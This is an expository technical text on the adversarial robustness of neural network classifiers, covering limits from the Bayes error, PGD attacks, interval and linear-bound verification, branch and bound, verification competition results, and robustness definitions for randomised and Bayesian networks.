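β = E_x [ 1 − max_k p(k | x) ]

Zhang and Sun use the Bayes error to derive an upper limit on robust accuracy for every classifier, however it was trained. A robust classifier has to extend each input's label to the whole ball around that input. In effect, it learns from a blurred version of the data, in which each class's probability at a point is its average over the surrounding ball. Blurring never lowers the Bayes error, because the largest of several averages is never greater than the average of the largest values. In the evenly spread example, blurring mixes the labels within 0.05 of the border and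 raises the Bayes error from 0 to 2.5%.

The loss of robust accuracy is larger than this increase, because an input within ε of a switch in the prediction counts as a failure whatever its label. Zhang and Sun therefore count the whole strip around the border as lost and add the label uncertainty outside it. For the evenly spread example, this gives a loss of 10%, which matches the direct calculation.

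They tested the limit on Moons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents with a known distribution. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and the limit on robust accuracy was 85.72%. A network trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%, leaving at most 1.48 percentage points to gain. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, they calculated a limit of 67.49%. The best published methods had raised certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs with both a correct prediction and a proof of robustness, from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

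The CIFAR-10 figure is much less certain than the one for Moons. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it from the images in the data set, and such estimates are unreliable with 3,072 inputs. Their limit of 67.49% is also for a radius of 2/255, only a quarter of the conventional one. Bartoldson and colleagues reported that the best networks of 2024 withstood attacks on slightly more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images, which exceeds the supposed limit if those attacks used a radius of 2/255 or more. This comparison suggests treating 67.49% as a rough estimate, although the underlying argument is sound. It does not refute the limit, because an attack can miss adversarial examples and make a network look more robust than it is.

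One objection is that the Bayes error hardly matters because classes in real data sets are well separated. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, acknowledge that people may doubt its relevance to simple tasks such as MNIST, where each image has one definite label. For photographs, they cite a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. This disagreement is good evidence that labels are uncertain, but it does not measure how close the images lie to a class border, and that closeness accounts for most of the calculated loss. In the first of their two papers, the Bayes error of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 was 3.1% to 5.2%, while the total loss was 25.0% to 32.7%.

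High dimension imposes a further limit, even when labels are certain. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for the random bit strings of the previous section. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all strings of n bits, an adversary who may flip about 1.17√n bits can turn half of all strings into ones it misclassifies. For n = 10,000 that is 117 bits, little more than 1% of the string. Twice as many flips are enough for 99% of strings. The proof covers every classifier with that error rate, but only for uniformly distributed bit strings. They note that results of this kind do not yet extend to images or speech.

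### Small balls and real attackers

A separate dispute concerns whether anyone who wants to fool a network would stay inside a small ball. Gilmer and colleagues examined papers that present robustness to small perturbations as a security measure. Nearly all of these papers give the attacker a randomly chosen input and allow only changes of norm up to ε. Gilmer and colleagues compared this rule with five kinds of attacker, who

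- must make a change that nobody can detect;
- may change a given input visibly if its content survives;
- may submit anything that does not look suspicious;
- may submit anything that carries a certain content;
- may submit anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues found realistic cases for every kind except the first, which is the closest to a small norm ball. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original x* to stay close to. A malware writer can change the program in any way that keeps it working. Even the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign is doubtful, since knocking the sign over takes less skill and works against any classifier. They add that a classifier is not obviously better if it gains robustness to invisible changes but recognises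 unaltered stop signs less well.

The usual reply is that robustness within small balls is a minimum requirement. An adversarial example in a small ball disproves robustness against any attacker whose options include that ball. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that an input changed by a sufficiently small amount in norm is indistinguishable from the original, and Tramèr and colleagues agree that classifiers should withstand imperceptible changes. On this view, failing the test is informative even though passing it provides little evidence of security.

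The reply justifies testing robustness in small balls, but not necessarily training for it. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks for robustness at different radii. Even the networks trained at radii below 0.1 matched human labels on the invariance-based examples less often than an undefended network did. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

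## Checking the definition with attacks and proofs

Disproving robustness is much easier than proving it. One adversarial example is enough, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A proof of robustness has to cover infinitely many inputs. Even if we count only 8-bit images, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values within 8/255 of the original, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

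An attack looks for an adversarial example, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of the annual verifier competition that follows from this difference. When two programs disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it.

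### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in smaller steps. The attacker chooses a loss L that grows as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, usually the training loss, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at x* or at a random point in T.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input values, keeping the weights fixed.
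3. Move every input value by a step size α in the direction that increases L.
4. If the new point lies outside T, replace it with the nearest point in T. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means cutting off each value at ε above or below its original.
5. Stop if the output is outside S. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where Π_T stands for the move back into T:

x ← Π_T( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x)) )

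Feng and colleagues give 10, 20 and 40 repetitions as standard. Attackers often also restart from many random points, because a single run can get stuck.

A small network shows the steps. It uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the most common nonlinear function in work on verification, and computes

score(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

It outputs "positive" if the score is above 0. At x* = (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both ReLU inputs are positive there, so the score near x* is 2x₂, and an attacker should lower x₂. Let ε = 0.6 and α = 0.4. The first step lowers x₂ from 0.5 to 0.1, where the score is 0.2. The second step would lower it to −0.3, outside T, so the projection sets it to −0.1. The score at (1, −0.1) is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the attack succeeds.

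### When a failed attack misleads

If PGD finds nothing, either T contains no adversarial example or the search missed one. Suppose someone adds a layer to the small network that rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth. A very small change to the input then has no effect on the score, so the gradient at x* is zero and PGD stays where it started. But (1, −0.1) is still an adversarial example, so the network is not robust even though the rounding has disabled the attack.

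Researchers call such gradients obfuscated. They have been a recurring problem in evaluating defences, many of which failed once someone carefully implemented a known attack or adapted one to the defence. According to Feng and colleagues, after nearly a decade of work the only results that have held up at the usual radii come from adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples.

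RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to produce an answer, because such features often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. It tests entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which do not use gradients, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

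The 2026 competition results give some idea of how often PGD misses a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searched for counterexamples only with PGD. The number of counterexamples is known for three of the four benchmarks below because other programs settled every case in them. The fourth benchmark is artificial, and its designers made its counterexamples hard for attacks such as PGD to find.

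| Benchmark | Most counterexamples found by any program | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 |
| Malware classification | 29 | 29 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 45 | 0 |

PGD missed no counterexamples on the two classification benchmarks, but it missed about a fifth of them for collision avoidance. The last row shows that a network can have many counterexamples that PGD does not find. Because that row comes from a test built for the purpose, it does not show how common such networks are elsewhere.

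### Proving robustness with intervals

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to prove robustness. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, starting with the inputs and working forward. The lower end of a sum is the sum of the lower ends. The lower end of a difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second. ReLU applies to both ends separately. For the small network, this gives:

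| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| x₂ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.8] |
| x₁ + x₂ | [1.3, 1.7] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [0.3, 0.7] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | [1.3, 1.7] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0.3, 0.7] | [0, 1.1] |
| Score, from intervals | [0.6, 1.4] | [−0.2, 2.1] |
| Score, exact range | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.4, 1.6] |

At ε = 0.1, the interval for the score lies entirely above 0, which proves that the network is robust even though the interval is twice as wide as the exact range. At ε = 0.3, the network is also robust because the true minimum score is 0.4, but the interval extends down to −0.2 and so does not prove robustness.

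The intervals are too wide because the method bounds each ReLU separately, although both receive the same x₁. The bound of −0.2 combines the lowest value of x₁ + x₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the highest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₁ = 1.3, and no single input can satisfy both. For this network, the interval method gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so the method can prove robustness only for ε below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5.

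Such errors can build up from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Intervals give an output range of [−56, 32] for this network, while the exact range is [−33, 18.89].

Interval bound propagation is an incomplete verifier because it returns either "robust" or "unknown". It is still sound, meaning that it never returns "robust" when T contains an adversarial example.

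### Tighter bounds from straight lines

Most leading verifiers use linear bounds, which keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within T needs no approximation, because it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. A ReLU whose input z can range from a negative l to a positive u is called unstable. The verifier bounds it from above by the straight line through its two end points:

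ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

At ε = 0.3, only the ReLU of x₁ − x₂ is unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. Its upper bound is about 0.917(x₁ − x₂) + 0.092, so

score ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35. This bound proves the robustness that the intervals could not, and is close to the true minimum of 0.4. The method is still incomplete, because at ε = 0.45 it gives a lower bound of −0.1 although the true minimum is 0.1.

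Marzari and colleagues tighten such bounds by estimating the range of each ReLU's input from random points in T. They report radii up to 3.62 times those of the worst-case methods they compared, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. They offer the method as a supplement to formal proofs because its bounds are statistical. These bounds do not establish deterministic robustness, since random sampling rarely hits the small pockets where Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples.

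### Complete verification

A complete verifier always reaches a decision if it has enough time. The usual method is branch and bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier first tries an incomplete method on the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one part where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. It then treats each part the same way until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample.

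In the small network at ε = 0.45, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough for a proof. Where x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Where it is negative, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. Both bounds are above 0, so the network is robust.

If the verifier splits every ReLU, the network is linear on each remaining part, and linear programming can decide each part exactly. The method is therefore complete, but it can be very slow because K ReLUs can produce 2^K parts. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 ReLUs, which could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ parts. Actual searches are far smaller because most branches end early. Ren and colleagues list tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 for five image networks. They also cut average verification time by 17% to 30% by skipping subproblems that were unlikely to be decisive.

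No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample, together with the on or off state of each ReLU, is quick to check. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" can be encoded as ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up such terms for all the conditions in a formula and use further ReLUs to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. It then has a counterexample exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which most computer scientists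 believe is impossible.

The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four programs solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it is of little use for predicting how hard a particular network of moderate size will be.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The share of images on which an attack fails is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on more of them. The share that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound, since the verifier might prove others robust if given more time.

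*Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10. The top network, from 2023, correctly classified 93.27% of unaltered images and 71.07% under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported a certified (proven) accuracy of 35.49% at the same radius, for a network that its developer describes as state of the art.

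Undecided cases account for little of this gap. The verifier reached no decision within 1,000 seconds on only 1.34% of the test images, so the second network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. Its training favoured tight bounds, which made proofs feasible but considerably lowered its accuracy, to only 57.19% on unaltered images. The first network might be much more robust than the second, but AutoAttack results cannot prove it.

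At the smaller radius of 2/255, a network of the same design reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%, compared with the best published figure of 62.84% in 2023. Its accuracy is close to the limit of 67.49% that Zhang and Sun estimated for any classifier. The verifier left another 6.58% of images undecided. If more than about 22% of those are robust, the network's robust accuracy exceeds the estimated limit.

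### Network sizes and the reliability of verifiers

The verification competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In July 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on four benchmarks show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty:

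| Networks | Parameters | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |

Verification settled every case for the largest network, but some of its neighbourhoods allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformers are thousands of times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their benchmark also leaves out images that a basic method can easily verify. These percentages therefore do not measure how often verification succeeds beyond the chosen test cases.

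A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main track, the program NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than the winner, but this result needs independent confirmation. That benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere.

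Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds numbers when it runs, so an output very close to the edge of S can fall on different sides in the two calculations. The 2026 organisers therefore gave full points to counterexamples that missed the output condition by at most 0.0001, but did not use them to penalise programs that had reported a proof.

### Why the weights must be fixed

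All the calculations in this section used known weights. In the small network, x₂ enters the first ReLU with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, and the linear bound depends on both weights. If a weight could take several values, the bound would have to allow for all of them, for example by using an interval for the weight as well. PGD also needs a specific function whose gradient it can follow.

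A single network drawn from a posterior meets this requirement, so a verifier can examine it, but the answer applies to that draw alone.

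## Why the definition is not enough when the network is random

Some models draw new weights for each image, and others add noise to the image or pick the label at random. The output of such a model at x is not a single value, so the statement that every output lies in S has no definite meaning until we specify which random draws it refers to.

### Sources of randomness

A network with uncertain weights makes random predictions if it draws one set of weights from its posterior for each prediction instead of averaging over many. Monte Carlo dropout does this when each prediction uses a single random set of switched-off units. Adding random noise to the weights of an ordinary trained network every time it runs also makes its predictions random, without any Bayesian justification.

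Noise can also enter the image or one of the layers. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first defence to explicitly use randomness at prediction time appeared in a 2017 competition. That defence applied a randomly chosen geometric transformation to each image before classifying it. Other defences add Gaussian noise to the numbers that one layer passes to the next, or set some of those numbers to zero at random.

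A randomised ensemble consists of several trained networks and runs one of them, chosen at random, on each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that this takes much less computation than an ordinary ensemble, which runs every member and adds up their outputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) requires the choice of network to be independent of the input, so that no attacker can influence it.

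Even when a network's weights are fixed, its label is random if the program treats the softmax values as probabilities and samples the label from them. Cardelli and colleagues include this sampling in the second of their two measures, the probability that the label drawn at x* differs from the label drawn at some point of T. This probability can be high wherever several classes have similar softmax values, even if those values hardly change across T.

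Finally, training is random because the initial weights and the order of the examples usually vary between runs. The standard definition applies to the network from a single run, but a claim about the training procedure concerns all the networks it might produce. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) treats training as a random process and certifies, with a stated confidence, how far an attacker can alter the training data while the trained model remains accurate.

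The sources of randomness that act at prediction time can be described as probability distributions over deterministic classifiers. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes random ensembles, weight noise and input noise this way. With input noise, for example, each noise pattern η turns a classifier h into one that answers h(x + η) at x. Sampled labels also fit this description. The program can draw a number u between 0 and 1 and answer "positive" if u is below the softmax value of the positive class. Once u is known, the answer at every input is determined.

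The usual argument for deliberately adding randomness is that a network should be harder to fool if an attacker cannot predict its behaviour. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this intuitive but report that many randomised defences failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Where the definition breaks down

Suppose a two-class model samples its label at x*, returning "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1. Two independent draws at x* disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so under the prediction-change notion the model can fail even without any perturbation (ε = 0). With ten equally likely classes, two draws disagree with probability 0.9.

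The result also depends on how the two draws are related. If the program uses the same number u for both answers, they always agree at x*. Sharing u does not change the output distribution, so the distribution alone does not determine how often the two answers disagree.

Comparing each answer with the true label requires only one draw, but the result is a probability rather than a yes or a no. If the true label is "positive", the model is wrong with probability 0.1. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore extends the definitions of accuracy and error to include the classifier's own randomness.

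The words "for all" cause a further problem if the model makes a new random draw for every input. Suppose the correct label has probability 0.9 everywhere in T. The model then answers correctly at 10 chosen points with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This probability goes to zero as the number of points grows, and T usually contains infinitely many, so such a model would practically never count as robust, however small its error rate.

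Suppose the model instead draws its weights once and keeps them for all of T. Before the draw, the truth value of the robustness statement is a random variable, equal to 1 if the drawn network is robust and 0 if not. Cardelli and colleagues estimate its mean by drawing networks and checking each one.

Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives an example with five possible classifiers. Three of them, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.10, are correct throughout a ball around a test point. Of the other two, one is wrong everywhere in the ball and one is wrong in part of it. A classifier drawn from this distribution is therefore robust with probability 0.66. Wicker acknowledges that a value like 0.513 does not show whether the model as a whole has an adversarial example.

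### Requiring robustness for every possible draw

One could keep a yes-or-no definition by requiring every weight vector with positive probability to give a robust network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) give a reason to do this in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They study networks that control systems such as vehicles, and argue that a 99.9% probability of safety is not enough if millions of vehicles are on the road.

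A Gaussian posterior cannot meet the requirement, because it gives some probability to weights arbitrarily far from their means. Suppose the weights of the two-input classifier with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are independent Gaussians with means 2 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5. At x* = (1, 0.5), the score has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.56. It is 0 or lower with probability 0.4%, so about one drawn network in 270 misclassifies x* itself. Reducing both standard deviations to 0.1 lowers this probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. In practice, no draw will ever produce such a network, but the probability is still not zero, so the requirement fails.

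Lechner and colleagues solve this by cutting off the tails of the distribution. They look for a range around each mean such that every network with all its weights in range is safe, and reject any draw with a weight outside its range. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5, let ε be 0.2. The lowest score in the neighbourhood is positive for every network whose weights both lie less than 0.6 from their means. About 59% of draws meet this condition, and the model would reject the rest.

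This makes the universal statement true, but for a different model. It also discards many good networks, since about 95% of draws in this example are robust at ε = 0.2. A better-shaped set of weights would keep more of them.

The requirement that every possible network be robust is easier to meet if there are only finitely many networks, as with a stored list of draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The least robust network then sets the limit on ε, no matter how improbable it is.

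### An example with three networks

Suppose the posterior contains only three classifiers. Each computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "positive" if the score is above 0. The true class at x* = (1, 0.5) is positive, and T is again an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x*. As before, the critical radius, at which a classifier stops being robust, is its score at x* divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

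| Network | Weights | Probability | Score at x* | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | (3, −4) | 0.2 | 1 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |

All three networks classify x* correctly. At ε = 0.4, the lowest scores in T are 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and −1.8 for C. A and B are robust and C is not, so a drawn network is robust with probability 0.8. If every possible draw had to be robust, C would limit ε to less than 1/7, even if its probability were one in a million.

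Now let ε be 0.8, which is above all three critical radii, so no draw is robust. A and C have their lowest scores at the same corner of T, (0.2, 1.3), where A's score is −0.9 and C's is −4.6. B's score there is 1.5, so B still classifies that point correctly. To fool B, an attacker has to lower both coordinates. At (0.2, −0.3), B's score is −0.1, but A and C both classify that point correctly.

No single point in T fools all three networks. B is wrong only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which requires a negative x₂ because x₁ is at least 0.2. When x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, A and C both have positive scores and are correct. The most damaging single point is therefore (0.2, 1.3), where a randomly drawn network is still correct with probability 0.3.

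### The order of "for all" and "probability"

There are thus two ways to put a probability into the definition, and they give 0 and 0.3 at the same radius. One is the probability that a drawn network is correct at every point of T. The other is the probability of a correct answer at a single point, taken at the worst point of T. They always satisfy

P(all x in T are classified correctly) ≤ min_{x in T} P(x is classified correctly)

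The reason is that a network that is correct everywhere in T is also correct at any particular point. The probability on the left therefore cannot exceed the probability of a correct answer at any point, including the worst one. For the three networks, the two sides are:

| Radius ε | Networks that are not robust | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/7 | none | 1 | 1 |
| from 1/7 to below 0.5 | C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
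| from 0.5 to below 0.75 | A, C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| from 0.75 to below 1 | A, B, C | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 or more | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |

The two sides differ only when the networks that can fail need different perturbations to do so. A and C fail at the same corner, so they do not make the two sides differ. Once ε reaches 1, the neighbourhood contains the point (0, 0), where all three networks have a score of 0 and give the answer "negative".

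Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player chooses a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. They prove that the adversarial risk of a random classifier is the average adversarial risk of its networks minus the average gap over the data. At ε = 0.8, the networks' average risk at the input x* is 1 and the gap is 0.3, so the random classifier's risk there is 0.7.

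The gap may be small in real networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that it is very difficult to make two networks fail at different perturbations for a large share of inputs, because the adversarial examples of different networks overlap.

### What the attacker knows

The left side of the inequality describes an attacker who sees the drawn weights before choosing a perturbation. At ε = 0.8, this attacker uses (0.2, 1.3) against A or C and (0.2, −0.3) against B, and always succeeds. The right side describes an attacker who knows all three networks and their probabilities but must choose one point before the draw. This attacker's best choice is (0.2, 1.3), which fails if B is drawn.

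Most theory of randomised defences concerns an attacker who must choose a perturbation without knowing the random draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier fully and can query it without limit, but can neither know nor control the draw.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this restriction can matter over a whole data set. In its example, half of the inputs are at 0 and are negative, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all positive. An attacker may move each input by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only below −1/2, and another only above 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong by moving the inputs at 0 into the region that classifier labels positive and moving the other inputs to 0.

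Now suppose the classifier is chosen by a coin toss. An attacker who cannot see the result has to move the inputs at 0 either left or right, and each direction causes only one of the classifiers to misclassify them. Half of the attacks on these inputs fail, so the adversarial risk falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker can see the result, the risk stays at 1.

Which attacker is realistic depends on how the model is used. If a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in every device, anyone who takes a device apart can read the weights. If a server draws a new network for each image and keeps its random numbers secret, attackers have to choose their image without knowing which network will process it.

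Gnecco Heredia and colleagues study the average error rate, but they mention work in which the attacker may try several times and needs only one error. In the three-network example at ε = 0.4, a single attempt can succeed only if the server draws C, which happens with probability 0.2. If the server makes a new draw for every query, ten attempts produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it keeps one draw for all queries, the probability stays at 0.2.

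At ε = 0.8, the model is less robust if it keeps the same draw between attempts. An attacker can try (0.2, 1.3) and then (0.2, −0.3), and one of the two is certain to work. With a new draw for each attempt, the best pair of attempts succeeds with probability 91%. A robustness figure for a random model therefore needs to be reported with how long each draw is kept and how many attempts the attacker gets.

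### When the standard definition still applies

No new definition is needed if the deployed predictor is a fixed function. A Bayesian network that averages over its entire posterior is a fixed function, because its average at each input does not change. Wicker points out that the resulting classifier is deterministic, as long as a fixed rule settles ties. A network that averages over a stored list of posterior draws, or always uses the same single draw, is also a fixed function. So is a network with added noise if the program resets its random number generator to the same seed for every image, because the same image then always receives the same noise.

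An average over newly drawn networks is still random. Suppose the exact average for the positive class is 0.52 and the softmax values of individual networks have a standard deviation of 0.3. An average over 100 draws then has a standard deviation of 0.03 and falls below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. In those cases the model predicts the negative class, even though the image is unchanged.

Randomness also affects tests that use attacks. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) note that the attacker computes a perturbation from one set of random draws while the model answers with another. Using more draws strengthens the attack, but they find that it cannot completely remove the effect of the randomness. A failed attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a random network than for a fixed one.

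For two-class problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every random classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher, so randomness is unnecessary in principle. However, this deterministic classifier may lie outside the family of networks that the designer started with. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that the theory is less complete for more than two classes.

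### Three ways to repair the definition

For models that do answer at random, Pinot and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing definition of adversarial robustness covered "probabilistic mappings". By this they meant functions that assign a probability distribution over outputs to each input, from which the model then draws its answer. The claim was slightly too strong if an error rate under attack counts as a measure of robustness, since the 2018 work on randomised defences had already extended accuracy and error to random classifiers. Cardelli and colleagues published their measure for Bayesian networks in the same year as Pinot and colleagues. Since then, researchers have used three main approaches:

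- Draw a network, ask whether it is robust on T, and report the probability that it is. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) calls this probability P_safe.
- Average the outputs over the posterior first, and apply the standard definition to the resulting fixed function.
- Keep the random answers, and limit either how much their distribution may change within T or how high the expected error may rise.

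The last approach, limiting the change in the distribution, requires some tolerance, because otherwise even a shift in the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.89 would count as a failure. Pinot and colleagues therefore set a limit on the distance between the output distributions at x* and at the perturbed input. The alternative is expected error, which *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses for adversarial risk. This is the probability of a wrong answer at the worst point of each neighbourhood, averaged over the data. For the three networks at ε = 0.8, the probability at the worst point in the neighbourhood of x* is 0.7.

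Each approach reduces to the deterministic definition if all the probability is on one network. P_safe is then 0 or 1, and the average is that network's output. The output distribution puts all its probability on one label, so it either stays the same or moves entirely to another label, and the expected error at any point is 0 or 1.

For a random model, judging robustness by individual draws and judging it by the averaged prediction can lead to different conclusions. In Wicker's example with five classifiers, only 66% of draws are robust, yet the averaged prediction is correct throughout the same ball.

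## The probability that a sampled network is robust

P_safe treats the weights as the only random quantity. For a neighbourhood T and a safe set S, it is

P_safe(T, S) = P( f^w(x) is in S for all x in T )

where w is a draw from the posterior p(w | D). The condition in brackets is the deterministic definition of robustness, and the probability concerns only which network the draw produces. Inputs have no distribution here, so a single adversarial example in T makes a drawn network unsafe.

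### Safe weights

For fixed T and S, every weight vector gives either a robust network or one that is not robust. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* calls the set of all robust ones the maximal safe set of weights:

H = {w : f^w(x) is in S for all x in T}

A drawn network is robust exactly when its weights lie in H. These are two descriptions of the same event, so they have the same probability:

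P_safe(T, S) = P(w is in H) = ∫_H p(w | D) dw

P_safe is therefore the share of the posterior that falls on safe weights. In the three-network example at ε = 0.4, H contains A and B but not C, so P_safe is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

If the posterior puts all its probability on one weight vector w₀, the integral is 1 when w₀ lies in H and 0 otherwise. P_safe is then 1 exactly when f^w₀(x) is in S for all x in T, which is the deterministic definition.

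For example, when x* = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the two-input classifier with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a lowest score in T of w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.2(|w₁| + |w₂|). H is the set of pairs (w₁, w₂) for which this is positive, which is a wedge in the plane. The Gaussian posterior of the previous section, with means 2 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, has about 95% of its mass in the wedge, so P_safe is about 0.95.

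For a realistic network, H has no simple formula and lies in a space with one dimension per weight. Even deciding whether one weight vector belongs to H requires solving a full verification problem. Researchers therefore either estimate P_safe from random draws or bound it by finding parts of H that are easy to describe.

### The two measures of 2019

Cardelli and colleagues defined their measures as probabilities of failure. The output-deviation measure is

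p₁ = P( ‖σ(f^w(x)) − σ(f^w(x*))‖ > δ for some x in T )

They call a Bayesian network robust with probability at least 1 − η if p₁ is at most η. This definition compares each drawn network's outputs on T with its own output at x*, so the safe set changes from draw to draw. A draw that misclassifies x* still passes if it gives nearly the same wrong answer throughout T. P_safe would count that draw as a failure if S were fixed and based on the true label.

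The value of p₁ depends strongly on the tolerance δ. Suppose the three networks turn their scores into a probability of "positive" with the two-class softmax, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). At ε = 0.4, this probability differs from its value at x* by at most 0.24 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.59 for C. Only C fails with δ = 0.3, so p₁ is 0.2, but lowering δ to 0.2 makes A fail too and raises p₁ to 0.7.

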